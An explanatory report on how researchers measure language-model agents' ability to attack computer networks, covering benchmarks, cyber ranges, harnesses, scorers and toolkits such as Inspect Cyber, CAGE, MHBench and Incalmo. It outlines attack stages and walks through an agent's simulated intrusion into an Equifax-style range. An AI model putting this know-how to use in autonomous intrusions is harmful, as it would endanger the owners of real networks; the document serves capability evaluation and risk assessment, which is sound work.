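# Measuring the network attack capability of language models with open toolkits: design choices and pitfalls

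## What is being measured when a language model is tested on attacking a network?

A network attack evaluation tests whether a language model can break into computers and move between them. Researchers build an isolated practice network with deliberate weaknesses, connect the model to security software, set a goal such as reading a protected file, and record how far the model gets. Developers, universities and governments run such tests. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests by Meta of its Llama 3 models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the cyber abilities of advanced models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how its methods have moved from questions in a chat window to simulated attacks on whole networks.

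### Model, agent and network

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness (some researchers say "scaffold"), which is software that supplies instructions, tools and a memory, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. An agent is a language model working in this loop, where it issues an action, receives the result and then issues the next action. Each computer on the network is a host, and the agent normally works from one host that the evaluators have set up as the attacker's machine. The toolkit consists of the test networks, attacker machine, harness, scorer and logs.

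Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, define the loop by three operations, which the agent repeats at every time step *t*:

rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)
sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)
mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

The model reads the memory *m* and writes a response *r*, which contains an action *a*. The harness carries out the action on the test environment, whose state *s* may change, and returns an observation *o*, such as the text a command printed. It then adds the response and the observation to the memory. The cycle stops when the agent submits an answer or runs out of permitted steps. The model itself only reads the memory and writes the response, and what it can read depends on how the harness updates the memory. Zhang and colleagues kept only the initial prompt and the last three responses and observations, so a password found ten steps earlier would no longer be in the memory unless the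 model had repeated it in a more recent response.

An attack on a network passes through several stages. The attacker first finds services, which are programs that accept connections, and the hosts they run on. The attacker then gains first access by using a software flaw, a faulty setting or a stolen password to take control of one machine. Next is movement between hosts, or "lateral movement", in which the attacker reaches further machines, often with passwords found along the way. Finally, the attacker reaches the goal of the intrusion, such as copying data or locking files for ransom. Movement between hosts may take up most of an intruder's time. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, cites an estimate of about 80%, but the figure comes from a security company's 2016 white paper that is no longer online.

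### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is a knowledge quiz. SecQA consists of multiple-choice questions drawn from a single textbook, while CyberMetric takes its questions from standards, research papers and books. A quiz is easy to run and mark, but a model can correctly answer questions about a flaw and still fail to exploit it on a live machine. Public questions also carry a risk of contamination, meaning the model may have been trained on the questions and their answers.

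In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent has to take actions to solve one security puzzle and find a hidden string, the "flag", so the scorer only has to compare strings. Competition designers build these puzzles to be solvable and often include hints, which Missotten and colleagues point out real systems rarely offer. Competitors also publish their solutions, so contamination remains a problem. According to AISI, even expert-level puzzles test particular skills in isolation. The agent does not have to work out, for example, which of thirty machines to investigate.

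A single-host task gives the agent one complete computer to attack. Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations*, the public instructions for one of Meta's tests, describes a set-up with one attacker machine, one Windows target and a default limit of 100 turns. The agent must link several stages of an attack, but it has no other machine to attack once it controls the target, so the test doesn't measure whether it could move through a network. Single-host tasks overlap with CTF tasks, since many also use a flag to mark success.

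In a multi-host test, the model must attack through several hosts to reach its goal. The test runs on a cyber range, an isolated practice network built for attack or defence exercises. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. An early mistake can affect later steps, because they depend on what the agent found and remembered. However, AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network and have no active defenders. Break-ins that depend on deceiving an employee are also hard to simulate reliably.

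Missotten and colleagues tried to measure how much of an attack existing benchmarks cover by mapping six of them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Lateral movement, which means moving between hosts, had a share of zero in two of them, NYU-CTF-Bench and AI-Pentest-Benchmark. Its share was largest, at 11%, in MHBench, a set of ten networks with 25 to 50 hosts each. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the MHBench figures rest on the reviewers' reading of the published descriptions, and a tally of techniques cannot show whether one step of a task depends on another. The two zeros are less open to doubt, and a high score on either of those benchmarks gives no direct evidence about a model's ability to move between hosts.

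### The early benchmarks and their successors

Three public benchmarks from 2024 influenced much of the later work. *Cybench* contains 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions, in categories that include cryptography, web security and forensics. Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team had needed to solve it in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, none of the eight models they tested solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

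Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, objected that such puzzles are gamified and usually involve one machine offering a single service. They designed 33 tasks to be closer to penetration testing, the professional practice of attacking a client's systems with permission. Twenty-two were exercises of the kind found in cybersecurity courses, and 11 used real, publicly documented vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2024. An autonomous agent solved 21% of all tasks and one of the 11 real-world cases. With a person assisting it, the agent solved 64% of all tasks. For the real-world cases, the researchers chose only vulnerabilities for which a public tool already contained a working exploit. Those cases therefore tested whether the agent could recognise a known weakness and apply a known method, not whether it could discover a new one.

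Meta's CyberSecEval 3 covered eight kinds of risk, including autonomous attack. Wan and colleagues connected Llama 3 models to an attacker machine and had them attempt the stages of a simulated ransomware attack on a single Windows server. In 85 runs, the models found open services efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview have since solved all the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran (35 of the 40), and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the strongest models, according to *Section 3*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names newer evaluations such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber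 within reach of novices* likewise concludes that CTF tasks may be approaching saturation, when the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them.

Researchers now mostly use larger ranges to test network attacks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) combines attacks on web applications with longer attacks across internal hosts. *RangeFactory* (2026) includes a benchmark of 1,148 ranges, which place each of 287 attack chains in four network settings. The best model in that study failed on nearly half of the ranges even with fuller information about the task, so this benchmark, unlike Cybench, can still measure improvement.

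### A score belongs to a whole configuration

A test of a language model's attack capability always measures the model together with its harness, tools, budget and test network. The same model can score differently if any of these other components changes.

*AgentCyberRange* therefore tests each model together with a harness. Entries such as "Codex + GPT-5.5" and "Claude Code + Opus-4.7" pair a model with its developer's own harness. When one pair beats another, the model may be stronger or its harness may be better, and the comparison alone doesn't show which. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 lacked a harness of their own, so *AgentCyberRange* ran both in Claude Code. Sharing a harness makes those two comparable with each other, but Anthropic designed Claude Code for different models.

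A better harness also doesn't help all models equally. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a fuller terminal and, separately, web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the original harness and GPT-4o did worse. Testing every model with the same harness therefore doesn't guarantee a fair ranking. Tools also affect results. Incalmo, a layer that turns high-level tasks chosen by the model into working commands, has improved models' results on multi-host attacks. Results can also differ between checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same model. AISI first saw Mythos Preview complete "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

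That post also contains a good example of a result stated with its conditions. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. AISI's measurements support this estimate only for its own testing set-up, a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and tasks similar to those in its suite.

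### Shipped behaviour, elicited capability and human uplift

Evaluators use these tests to ask three different things, and one number rarely serves for all of them.

Some evaluators want to know what a model does as shipped, with its safety training and filters in place and in the harness that customers use. A refusal is then a valid result, because an ordinary user would get the same one.

Others want to know what the model can do at its best. They try to draw out its strongest performance, which is called elicitation, by giving it better instructions, better tools or a larger budget, or by using a version without the training that makes it refuse. Wan and colleagues used such "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 when they tested whether it could write deceptive emails, so that refusals would not hide its ability. They did less elicitation in their autonomous attack test, and they acknowledge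 that they tried no advanced prompting strategies and that a skilled user who invested more effort might succeed where their agent failed. The failures in those 85 runs are evidence of how Llama 3 performs in a simple harness, but they don't establish the most it can do.

A third group measures how much the model helps a human attacker, usually called uplift, which requires an experiment with people. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, and gave each an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a similar challenge with Llama 3 405B. Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Results varied so much from person to person that the study could only have detected a large effect, and because everyone worked without the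 model first, some of the novices' gain may have come from practice. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against uplift.

The 64% that Gioacchini and colleagues obtained with human assistance shows what a person adds to an agent, not uplift, which is what an agent adds to a person. To measure uplift, one would need the same people to attempt the same tasks alone.

An autonomous toolkit test, in which no person intervenes once the agent starts, can measure shipped behaviour if the evaluators leave the safeguards on and use the product's own harness. It gives a lower bound on elicited capability, because a success shows that the model can do the task under at least one set of conditions, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right ones. AISI says that its token limit and simple harness understate what the models can do, and it accepts this so that it can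 compare models over time. Such a test cannot measure uplift. An agent that completes an attack alone suggests that its operator would need less skill, but someone must still obtain the model, set up the harness and gain access to a network, all of which the evaluators took care of in AISI's tests.

### Why evaluators use public tools

The attacker's machine in Cybench, AutoPenBench, CyberSecEval 3 and AgentCyberRange runs Kali Linux, a free version of the Linux operating system that comes with a large collection of security programs. One reason for the choice is that a university group can install working tools in an afternoon instead of writing its own, which leaves more time for the test networks.

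Open toolkits also make a test more realistic, because any attacker can use the same programs, but the match with real intrusions is only partial. Missotten and colleagues note that many intruders prefer to "live off the land", using legitimate programs already on the victim's machines, because this leaves fewer traces. An agent with a full set of attack tools and no one watching has little reason to do the same.

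The strongest reason to use an open toolkit is that others can inspect it. When Zhang and colleagues published Cybench, AISI and OpenAI were already using CTF tasks of several difficulty levels, but outsiders could not readily run those tests. Gioacchini and colleagues similarly complain that the code for AutoAttacker, an earlier agent with its own 14 tasks, had not been released. With a public toolkit, a sceptic can read the harness, rerun the test and find out whether a failure came from the model or from a broken tool. In June 2026, AISI announced that it was open-sourcing parts of the research software behind its evaluations. The drawback of openness is contamination, because published tasks and solutions can end up in the training data of later models. Publishing the tools while keeping some of the test networks private reduces this risk, but outsiders then cannot check those networks.

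### Capability and risk

A model's success in attacking a practice network shows only part of the risk it poses outside that network. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, use the standard three parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. In their account, a benchmark identifies a hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate. The rest of that estimate depends on whether attackers adopt the technology, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little expertise and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who the attackers are and whether the model enables a kind of attack they previously couldn't carry out.

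Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported attacks in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Another monitoring group recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never what limited attackers, but they acknowledge that attackers may adopt new tools gradually, so the increase could come later. The data end too early to show which explanation is right, and cover only models far weaker than those of 2026. Even with newer models, a test of one step in a crime cannot show whether that step was what held criminals back.

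Test scores can also understate a model's capability. An attacker with time and money may build a better harness than the one in the benchmark. RAND also observed one model saving time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Tests normally exclude this effect because evaluators reset the network before each trial, but a company that has only half repaired the damage from one intrusion gives the next attacker a head start.

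Arguments about individual models often fail to separate capability from real-world harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a sceptical argument that the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. The benchmark comparison is evidence about capability. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of what either model can do, because it could also be due to safeguards on the product, slow adoption by criminals or competent defence. AISI's conclusion from "The Last Ones" stays closer to what was measured. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks by itself once someone has given it access, but it cannot say for sure whether the model could do the same to a well-defended network.

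## How is an evaluation toolkit assembled from public parts?

Most of the work in a network attack evaluation goes into building ordinary infrastructure. Before a model can issue a command, someone has to build the practice network, prepare the attacker's machine, connect the model and write the scripts that run each trial, which is one independent attempt from a freshly reset environment. AISI argued in its announcement of *Inspect Cyber* that teams kept rewriting this code for every new benchmark, which left less time for the test networks and made results harder to reproduce. Open toolkits provide much of the code, but users still have to make a decision at each layer, and many of these decisions affect the score.

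### The test network

The builder first has to decide whether each host will be a container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated group of programs and files that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. A virtual machine is a complete computer in software, with its own operating system. Containers start quickly and need little memory. Fudan University's *AgentCyberRange* ran all its experiments on one server with 32 processor cores, although its eight ranges have 156 hosts in total.

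Containers are cheap, but Linux containers can't run Windows, so they leave out Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage staff accounts and computers. *AgentCyberRange* and *RangeFactory* both use containers, and neither covers attacks on Windows domains, the groups of computers that Active Directory manages. For comparison, *AEGIS* (2026) describes a network from a large cyber defence exercise in which 37 of the 46 machines ran Windows. Containers on one server also share a kernel, so a builder can't give one host a kernel flaw that the others don't have.

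Virtual machines can avoid both problems, but they need more memory and upkeep and are slower to reset. Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) used them for ten CTF tasks in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes GOAD, a practice network built around Active Directory, as closer to a real company network than the single-host and container-based alternatives, but notes that multi-host networks are relatively expensive to build and maintain.

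Containers and virtual machines both emulate a network: real programs run on every host, and a command works or fails for the same technical reasons as it would elsewhere. A simulated network has no such hosts. A program stores a description of each host and its weaknesses, and when the agent chooses an action, the program works out the result from a set of rules. (Researchers also say that an emulated range "simulates" a company, but there the word only means that the range imitates one.)

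A simulation can run many trials on a laptop and reset instantly. However, the agent can take only the actions the designer has written, and an action usually succeeds whenever its conditions are met. The test therefore measures whether a model chooses sensible steps, not whether it can carry them out. This omission is serious because *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) found that agents on an emulated network often chose a useful step and then wrote a command that didn't work. A simulation also contains only the weaknesses its designer included, whereas agents in *AgentCyberRange* found exploitable flaws that the builders hadn't listed, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

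Low cost matters to groups without their own servers. *DefenderBench*, an open toolkit that includes a network-intrusion environment, lists affordability among its design aims. It also tests how well models detect malicious content and analyze vulnerable code, as well as their general security knowledge, so a model's overall score reflects more than its ability to attack networks.

### The attacker machine, the harness and the model

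The builder chooses which tools to install on the attacker's machine and how much help to give with them. *AgentCyberRange* uses an Ubuntu Linux container with the kind of tools that come with Kali Linux. The researchers added tools based on their own experience of penetration testing, wrote short instructions for using them and let the agent install more during a trial. With the instructions, a model doesn't have to remember how each program works. If the agent can install software, a missing program need not end the attempt, but installation requires a connection to the outside, through which the agent might also find a published solution. Al-Kaswan and colleagues made web search optional, so an evaluator can run the same task with and without it.

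Public tools also change. According to AISI's *Configuration Validation*, a change in Kali Linux once made many evaluations impossible to solve. A builder can keep every program at a fixed version, which keeps the test stable but gradually leaves the agent with outdated tools. The builder can also accept updates and recheck the tasks after each one.

The main choice of harness is between one shared by all models and each model's own. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's general evaluation software, supplies a simple shared one. An example in the institute's guide lets the model submit up to three answers, a small setting that gives it two more chances than a single-answer rule would. Public harnesses don't always work on a new network without changes. *AEGIS* had to modify Cochise, a harness designed for multi-host attacks, and OpenHands, a general coding harness, before testing them on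 its exercise network.

Connecting a toolkit to a model requires choosing a model version, provider and settings. *AgentCyberRange* lists the version of each harness, the model snapshot and the company that served it, so another group can try to request the same combination. Providers do not always allow identical settings. *RangeFactory* set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 for three models, but the provider of Kimi-K3 required at least 1. A provider's safeguards can also prevent testing. Singer and colleagues could not evaluate OpenAI's "o" models or GPT-5 because a safeguard in the public interface blocked attacks, so the lack of results for these models is not evidence about their ability.

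### The orchestrator, the scorer and the logs

The orchestrator is the software that deploys a network, starts the agent, stops it at the limit and restores the network for the next trial. Its builder has to decide how many trials to run at once. Singer and colleagues calculated that testing nine attack systems with ten models on 40 networks, five times each, would take 18,000 trials. At up to 75 minutes and $15 per trial, running them one after another would take up to 937 days and cost up to $270,000, so they tested a selection of combinations instead. Running trials in parallel reduces the total time but not the cost, and each trial needs its own network so that one agent's changes don't affect another's trial.

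The builder also needs a rule for trials in which the infrastructure breaks. *RangeFactory* collected 5,740 attack logs and had to discard 73 because the network failed to deploy or stopped working during the attempt. This is only about 1.3%, but an orchestrator that can't detect such faults would count them as model failures. Faults that affect one network more than others would also make that network look harder than it is.

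The scorer determines what counts as evidence of success. It can compare the agent's answer with a flag, examine the hosts themselves, or award partial credit for reaching checkpoints, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues do. For its separate set of web-application tasks, *AgentCyberRange* first confirms that the reported attack had a real effect, for example by checking that it retrieved a random string from a protected database. The scorer then compares the web address in the report with the one in the reference solution. Without this comparison, an agent could get credit for one flaw by exploiting another of the same type elsewhere in the application.

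Harnesses usually keep their own logs, but the formats differ. A toolkit can log every harness in one format by capturing the traffic between harness and model. The logs should also show why each trial ended, because toolkits treat the same ending differently. *AgentCyberRange* excluded 12 trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons, while *RangeFactory* counts a refusal as a failure. A model that refuses often would score lower under *RangeFactory*'s rule, and readers can convert between the two scores only if the logs record refusals separately.

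### Inspect Cyber: two files for each evaluation

AISI released *Inspect Cyber* (2025) as an open-source extension of Inspect. It is a framework for building tests, with no fixed set of networks, so users supply the tasks. Inspect provides the agent loop, the connections to models, the scorers and the logs. Each evaluation needs two configuration files, as AISI's *Evaluation Configuration* explains. One contains the task's name, the files to copy onto its hosts, any set-up script, the correct flag and a list of variants. The other describes the machines and how they are connected. Inspect supports Docker, which runs containers. Other developers have added support for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers, and Proxmox, which runs virtual machines.

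A variant is a version of a task that inherits every setting it does not override. A researcher can keep a network fixed and change only the prompt, or keep the prompt and add a protection to one vulnerable service. Any difference in scores beyond normal variation between trials is then due to that one change. AISI's *Project Structure* also recommends storing the attacker's machine once and sharing it between evaluations. This gives every task the same tools, but one faulty update can break all the tasks.

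Inspect Cyber's most useful feature for measurement is its support for solvability checks, which run a known solution to confirm that a task can be completed as configured. The builder writes the solution as a script and adds it as a variant. Inspect Cyber then runs the script in the real test environment without calling a model and passes the result through the normal scorer. A score below perfect suggests a problem with the task. AISI recommends repeating the check automatically whenever the code changes. Doing so would have revealed the Kali problem before anyone started a full evaluation.

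The check catches ordinary mistakes. For example, AISI warns that Inspect Cyber copies files onto a host only after the host's start-up routine has run. If a service needs one of those files when it starts, the task may be broken even though both configuration files look correct. An evaluator who saw only failed trials might then blame the model.

If a solution script goes directly to the flag's location, a passed check shows only that the flag exists, so AISI advises builders not to use privileged knowledge of the task in their solutions. Even a realistic script shows only that one route works, and it cannot reveal an unintended shortcut that would make the task easier than its builder believes. The Inspect version of Zhang and colleagues' Cybench tasks includes solution variants, but not necessarily for every task.

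*AgentCyberRange* argues that existing pipelines, including Inspect, offer limited support for running different ready-made harnesses under one interface and for deploying many targets in parallel, though the paper is presenting its own alternative. AISI reports that it used Inspect Cyber internally for several months before its release, on tasks ranging from CTF puzzles to ranges that imitate company networks and critical national infrastructure.

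### CAGE: one trial from deployment to logged score

CAGE, the pipeline that runs *AgentCyberRange*, consists of agent adapters, an agent manager, a benchmark manager and a verifier. To see what each part does, suppose researchers want to test GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness on a range with 15 hosts in three network segments. Five hosts lie on the intended attack path, and the other ten are decoys.

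The benchmark manager starts a fresh copy of the range's containers and the networks between them. Once the services respond, it makes only the entry points directly reachable. The agent manager starts a separate container for the attacker. Each system gets three attempts at a range, each with its own containers.

The adapter then translates the task description and the step limit into the command that starts Codex. Claude Code has its own adapter, which handles its different start command, login check and file locations. To add a new harness, a researcher writes an adapter and prepares a container, without changing the networks or the scorer.

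The agent now receives its prompt, which contains the goal, the entry points and a description of the tools. The researchers also tell the agent to leave a marker file on every host it takes over, and that reaching more hosts usually counts for more than gaining full control of one. An agent that knows the scoring rule can plan around it, so it might behave differently on the same range if the rule were secret. At the lowest of the three information levels, the agent gets no map of the network and no hints about the network's weaknesses.

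The agent works for up to 500 steps or two hours and may stop earlier if it considers the task complete. All traffic between Codex and the model passes through a proxy, a small relay program inside the attacker's container. The proxy records each request and reply, the tools used, the number of tokens and any errors.

During the attack, the verifier regularly checks each host for the marker file and counts the host as compromised once the file appears. If the task requires administrator rights, the file must be in a directory that only an administrator can write to. An agent therefore cannot earn credit by merely claiming success. However, an agent that took over a host but forgot to create the file would get no credit, so the result also depends on following an instruction unrelated to hacking. The rules also forbid the agent from placing files through the container software, since that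 would bypass the network it is supposed to attack.

When the trial ends, CAGE records the reason, such as completion, a timeout, a failed login or an exhausted step limit. It saves this with the proxy's logs and the verifier's results, then deletes the range. A researcher can read the trial step by step in a web viewer, which helps to explain an unexpected score. *AgentCyberRange* acknowledges that its verifiers may still miss partial progress or a valid route that the builders did not foresee.

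### MHBench: designed and generated networks

Singer and colleagues built MHBench to test multi-host attacks. The current version has 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. Scripts set the networks up on OpenStack, open-source software for running a private cloud. The researchers designed ten of the networks by hand and generated the other 30 with an algorithm. The ten hand-designed networks have 25 to 50 hosts each, which matches how *Hackers or Hallucinators?* and the review by Missotten and colleagues describe MHBench.

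Some of the hand-designed networks imitate real incidents. The largest of these is based on the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, and has two web servers and 48 databases with invented customer records. Its builders worked from a public report that described the main services and weaknesses but left out some details. For example, the report did not make clear whether a file of passwords that the attackers found also opened other systems, so the builders assumed that it contained only database passwords. Another network is based on the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator. Other hand-designed networks have simple shapes, such as a chain of 25 hosts in which each host holds a password for another.

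To build a network, the algorithm first creates two to four subnets, which are separate sections of the network, and makes one reachable from outside. It then connects the subnets at random and places 7 to 15 hosts in each. It selects 30% of the hosts on the internal subnets as critical assets, meaning hosts or data sets whose capture counts as reaching the goal. Finally, it creates an attack path to each critical asset and assigns a suitable weakness, such as outdated software or an exposed password, to every step. The algorithm allows all traffic between connected subnets, whereas a real company would usually restrict it with firewalls.

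The agent has to copy out protected data in ten of the 40 networks and gain full control of key hosts in the other 30. The hand-designed networks mostly have the first goal and the generated networks have the second, but the pipeline network is hand-designed and requires control of 15 hosts. Comparing designed with generated networks would therefore largely mean comparing data theft with control of hosts.

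For each trial, MHBench logs the conversation with the model, the tasks the agent carried out and the stages of the attack it reached. The scorer uses these logs to count the critical assets the agent acquired. A verifier confirms that every goal has at least one valid path to it. Most of the networks with reference solutions have only one successful path, which makes an agent's progress easier to follow but gives it little chance to find another route. The number of steps in a solution is a less reliable guide to difficulty, because Singer and colleagues give a range of 5 to 104 tasks across the benchmark but elsewhere count 246 for the Equifax network alone.

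### RangeFactory: attack chains assembled by software

Expert-designed networks take a lot of work to build, and they are much scarcer than isolated practice machines with one known flaw. *RangeFactory* automatically combines these machines into longer attacks, but two flaws that work separately may not work in sequence. For example, an attacker who can only read files after the first step cannot carry out a second step that requires running commands. The second step may also need a connection that the network blocks or a program that the first host lacks.

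The system's agents first attack each practice machine and test what kind of access they gain. They succeeded on 239 of 257 machines. For each of the 239, the agents record what the attack requires, what it makes possible and how they carried it out. The software then places these machines in network templates and checks whether each step provides what the next one needs. Of 23,789 proposed combinations, 1,840 passed.

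An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro then attacked all 1,840 candidate ranges from beginning to end with the recorded instructions. It completed 1,148 (62.4%), and the benchmark includes only these. A separate verifier confirmed each success against objectives that the agent couldn't see. Setting up a candidate and making the first full attempt took 16.2 minutes on average.

A sample of 200 candidate ranges provides good evidence that a solvability check has to include a complete attack. Of these, 190 passed the checks on their machines, services and connections, but the agent completed the attack on only 120, some after retries. A builder who had checked only the infrastructure would have accepted 70 ranges with no demonstrated attack. A check that an attack path exists in theory, like the one in MHBench, takes less effort but can miss the same kind of problem.

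The drawback is that the checking agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, influences which ranges are kept. Kimi-K3 completed 12 of 150 rejected ranges with the same instructions and budget, so the benchmark leaves out at least 12 solvable ranges. This gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro no obvious advantage in the later evaluation, where it came third of four models without the instructions.

The total of 1,148 also overstates the benchmark's variety, because each of the 287 attack chains appears four times, in networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. This repetition is useful for measuring the effect of network size, since the chain stays the same. But every chain runs in a straight line through three vulnerable hosts, and all the networks derive from five templates. MHBench has far fewer networks, but they vary more in shape and number of targets.

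### What the toolkits make public

Toolkits described as "open" differ in how much they release. *AgentCyberRange* publishes its range set-ups, the CAGE code and its data set. Singer and colleagues state that all the code for MHBench is public, but *AEGIS* reports that its researchers looked for the benchmark and found it was not yet available. *RangeFactory* plans to restrict exploit materials and full attack logs to approved research use, which lowers the risk of misuse but makes the solvability checks harder for outsiders to repeat. Singer and colleagues propose keeping some MHBench tests private to limit contamination. MHBench's generator could also help, since evaluators can use it to produce new networks that no model has seen.

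The host counts in the table can overstate how many hosts are part of an attack path. Of the 156 hosts in *AgentCyberRange*, 113 are decoys and only 43 belong to an attack path.

| Toolkit | What is public | Number of hosts | Goal type | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Cyber (AISI) | Framework, documentation and example tasks | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user, often a flag | Compares the answer with the flag; users can add other scorers |
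| DeepRed (Al-Kaswan and colleagues) | Open-source benchmark of ten tasks | One target challenge per task | CTF challenge | Partial credit for checkpoints |
| CAGE (*AgentCyberRange*) | Pipeline, range set-ups and data set | 15 to 23 per range, 156 in total | Take over as many hosts as possible | Looks for marker files on the hosts |
| MHBench (Singer and colleagues) | Networks, prompts and code | 22 to 50 per network | Copy protected data or control key hosts | Counts critical assets acquired |
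| RangeBench (*RangeFactory*) | Controlled release, with exploit materials and full logs restricted | About 7 to 50 visible machines per range | Reach three objectives in order | Independent verifier with hidden objectives |

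## How much of a score comes from the tools rather than the model?

The software around a model can affect its score more than the choice of model does. Singer and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 on all 40 networks of MHBench in two harnesses. In a simple harness, where the model had to write shell commands, it acquired a critical asset in 3 networks. With Incalmo, which the researchers built at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, it did so in 37.

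The difference of 34 networks is harder to interpret. Incalmo may have removed obstacles that hid the model's ability to plan an attack, or it may have done much of the attacking itself. The distinction matters outside research because developers use such results to assess risk. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists "Incalmo cyber ranges" among the evaluations for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities.

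### How Incalmo divides the work

A model's action abstraction is the level at which it acts. At the lowest level, the model writes every command itself and can use any program on the attacker's machine. Cybench and CyberSecEval 3 work this way. At a higher level, the model chooses from a short list of tasks, and other software turns each task into commands. Incalmo's list has five tasks: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges on a host, search a host for useful information, and copy data out.

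In Incalmo, the model only has to write a short function that names a task and the hosts, and a fixed program carries out the task. If the function contains an error, Incalmo returns the error message and the model can try again. The program for moving to a host checks which known weaknesses the host has, looks for a matching exploit in a small library and runs it. The program for copying data out finds the shortest route back to the attacker's machine. Singer and colleagues call these programs "agents", but the standard ones contain no language model.

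Incalmo also keeps a shared record of the hosts, services and passwords found on the network so far, which both the model and the fixed programs can read. A related service uses the record to work out possible routes to a given host, and another maintains control of the hosts already taken over.

The shared record keeps command output from filling the model's memory. On a network with dozens of hosts, an ordinary harness soon adds a lot of output to that memory, and most of it is irrelevant to the next step. A harness can delete old output, as Cybench's does, but the agent may then lose something it needs later. Incalmo stores the details outside the model, which retrieves only the part it needs. As the planner, Claude Sonnet 4 generated about 7,200 tokens per attack on average.

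In an attack on the Equifax-inspired network, Claude Sonnet 3.5 decided on the targets and the order of the tasks, while Incalmo's programs supplied the commands that carried them out. The model started with only a range of addresses. It had Incalmo run a scan, which found two web servers, and then move to one of them. The program for that task chose and ran the exploit. The model next called for a search of the server, which turned up passwords for 48 databases. It then had Incalmo enter each database, find the protected file and copy it out. The attack took 54 minutes. Some of the model's choices were wasteful, such as an early request for higher privileges on the attacker's own machine, where it already had full control.

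### Results with and without Incalmo

A new system looks better when it is compared with weak baselines. Singer and colleagues first tested existing systems on ten of the networks. These systems included the CyberSecEval 3 harness, an open-source security framework called CAI, and PentestGPT, which recommends commands for a person to enter. The researchers also wrote their own shell harness, ExpertPromptShell, with a prompt that a specialist at a leading model developer helped draft. ExpertPromptShell did best. With Claude Sonnet 4, it copied data from one of the 48 databases in the Equifax-inspired network and some of the data from a chain-shaped network. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it copied some data from the chain-shaped network only.

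The 3 successes out of 40 therefore come from the strongest alternative the researchers found. However, their baselines did not include a general coding harness such as Codex or Claude Code, which might have succeeded more often.

A network counts as a success here if the agent acquires any critical asset in any trial, which is a lenient rule. Incalmo also did better by number of assets acquired, with more than the shell harness in 37 networks and the same number in the other three. Those three must be the networks where Incalmo acquired nothing, so the shell harness acquired nothing there either.

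With Incalmo, the choice of model made less difference. Ten models, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, each succeeded in 6 to 9 of 10 networks. The lenient rule probably makes the models look more alike than they were. An earlier version of the paper, which covers ten networks and nine models, also reports complete successes, in which a model reached every goal. In the Equifax-inspired network, all six models in the main comparison copied some of the data, but only four copied all of it.

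In that earlier version, small models with Incalmo also did better than large models without it in nine of the ten networks. This comparison changes the model and the harness at the same time, but it can still reveal something about the harness. Let S(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. Then:

S(small, Incalmo) − S(large, shell) = [S(small, Incalmo) − S(small, shell)] − [S(large, shell) − S(small, shell)]

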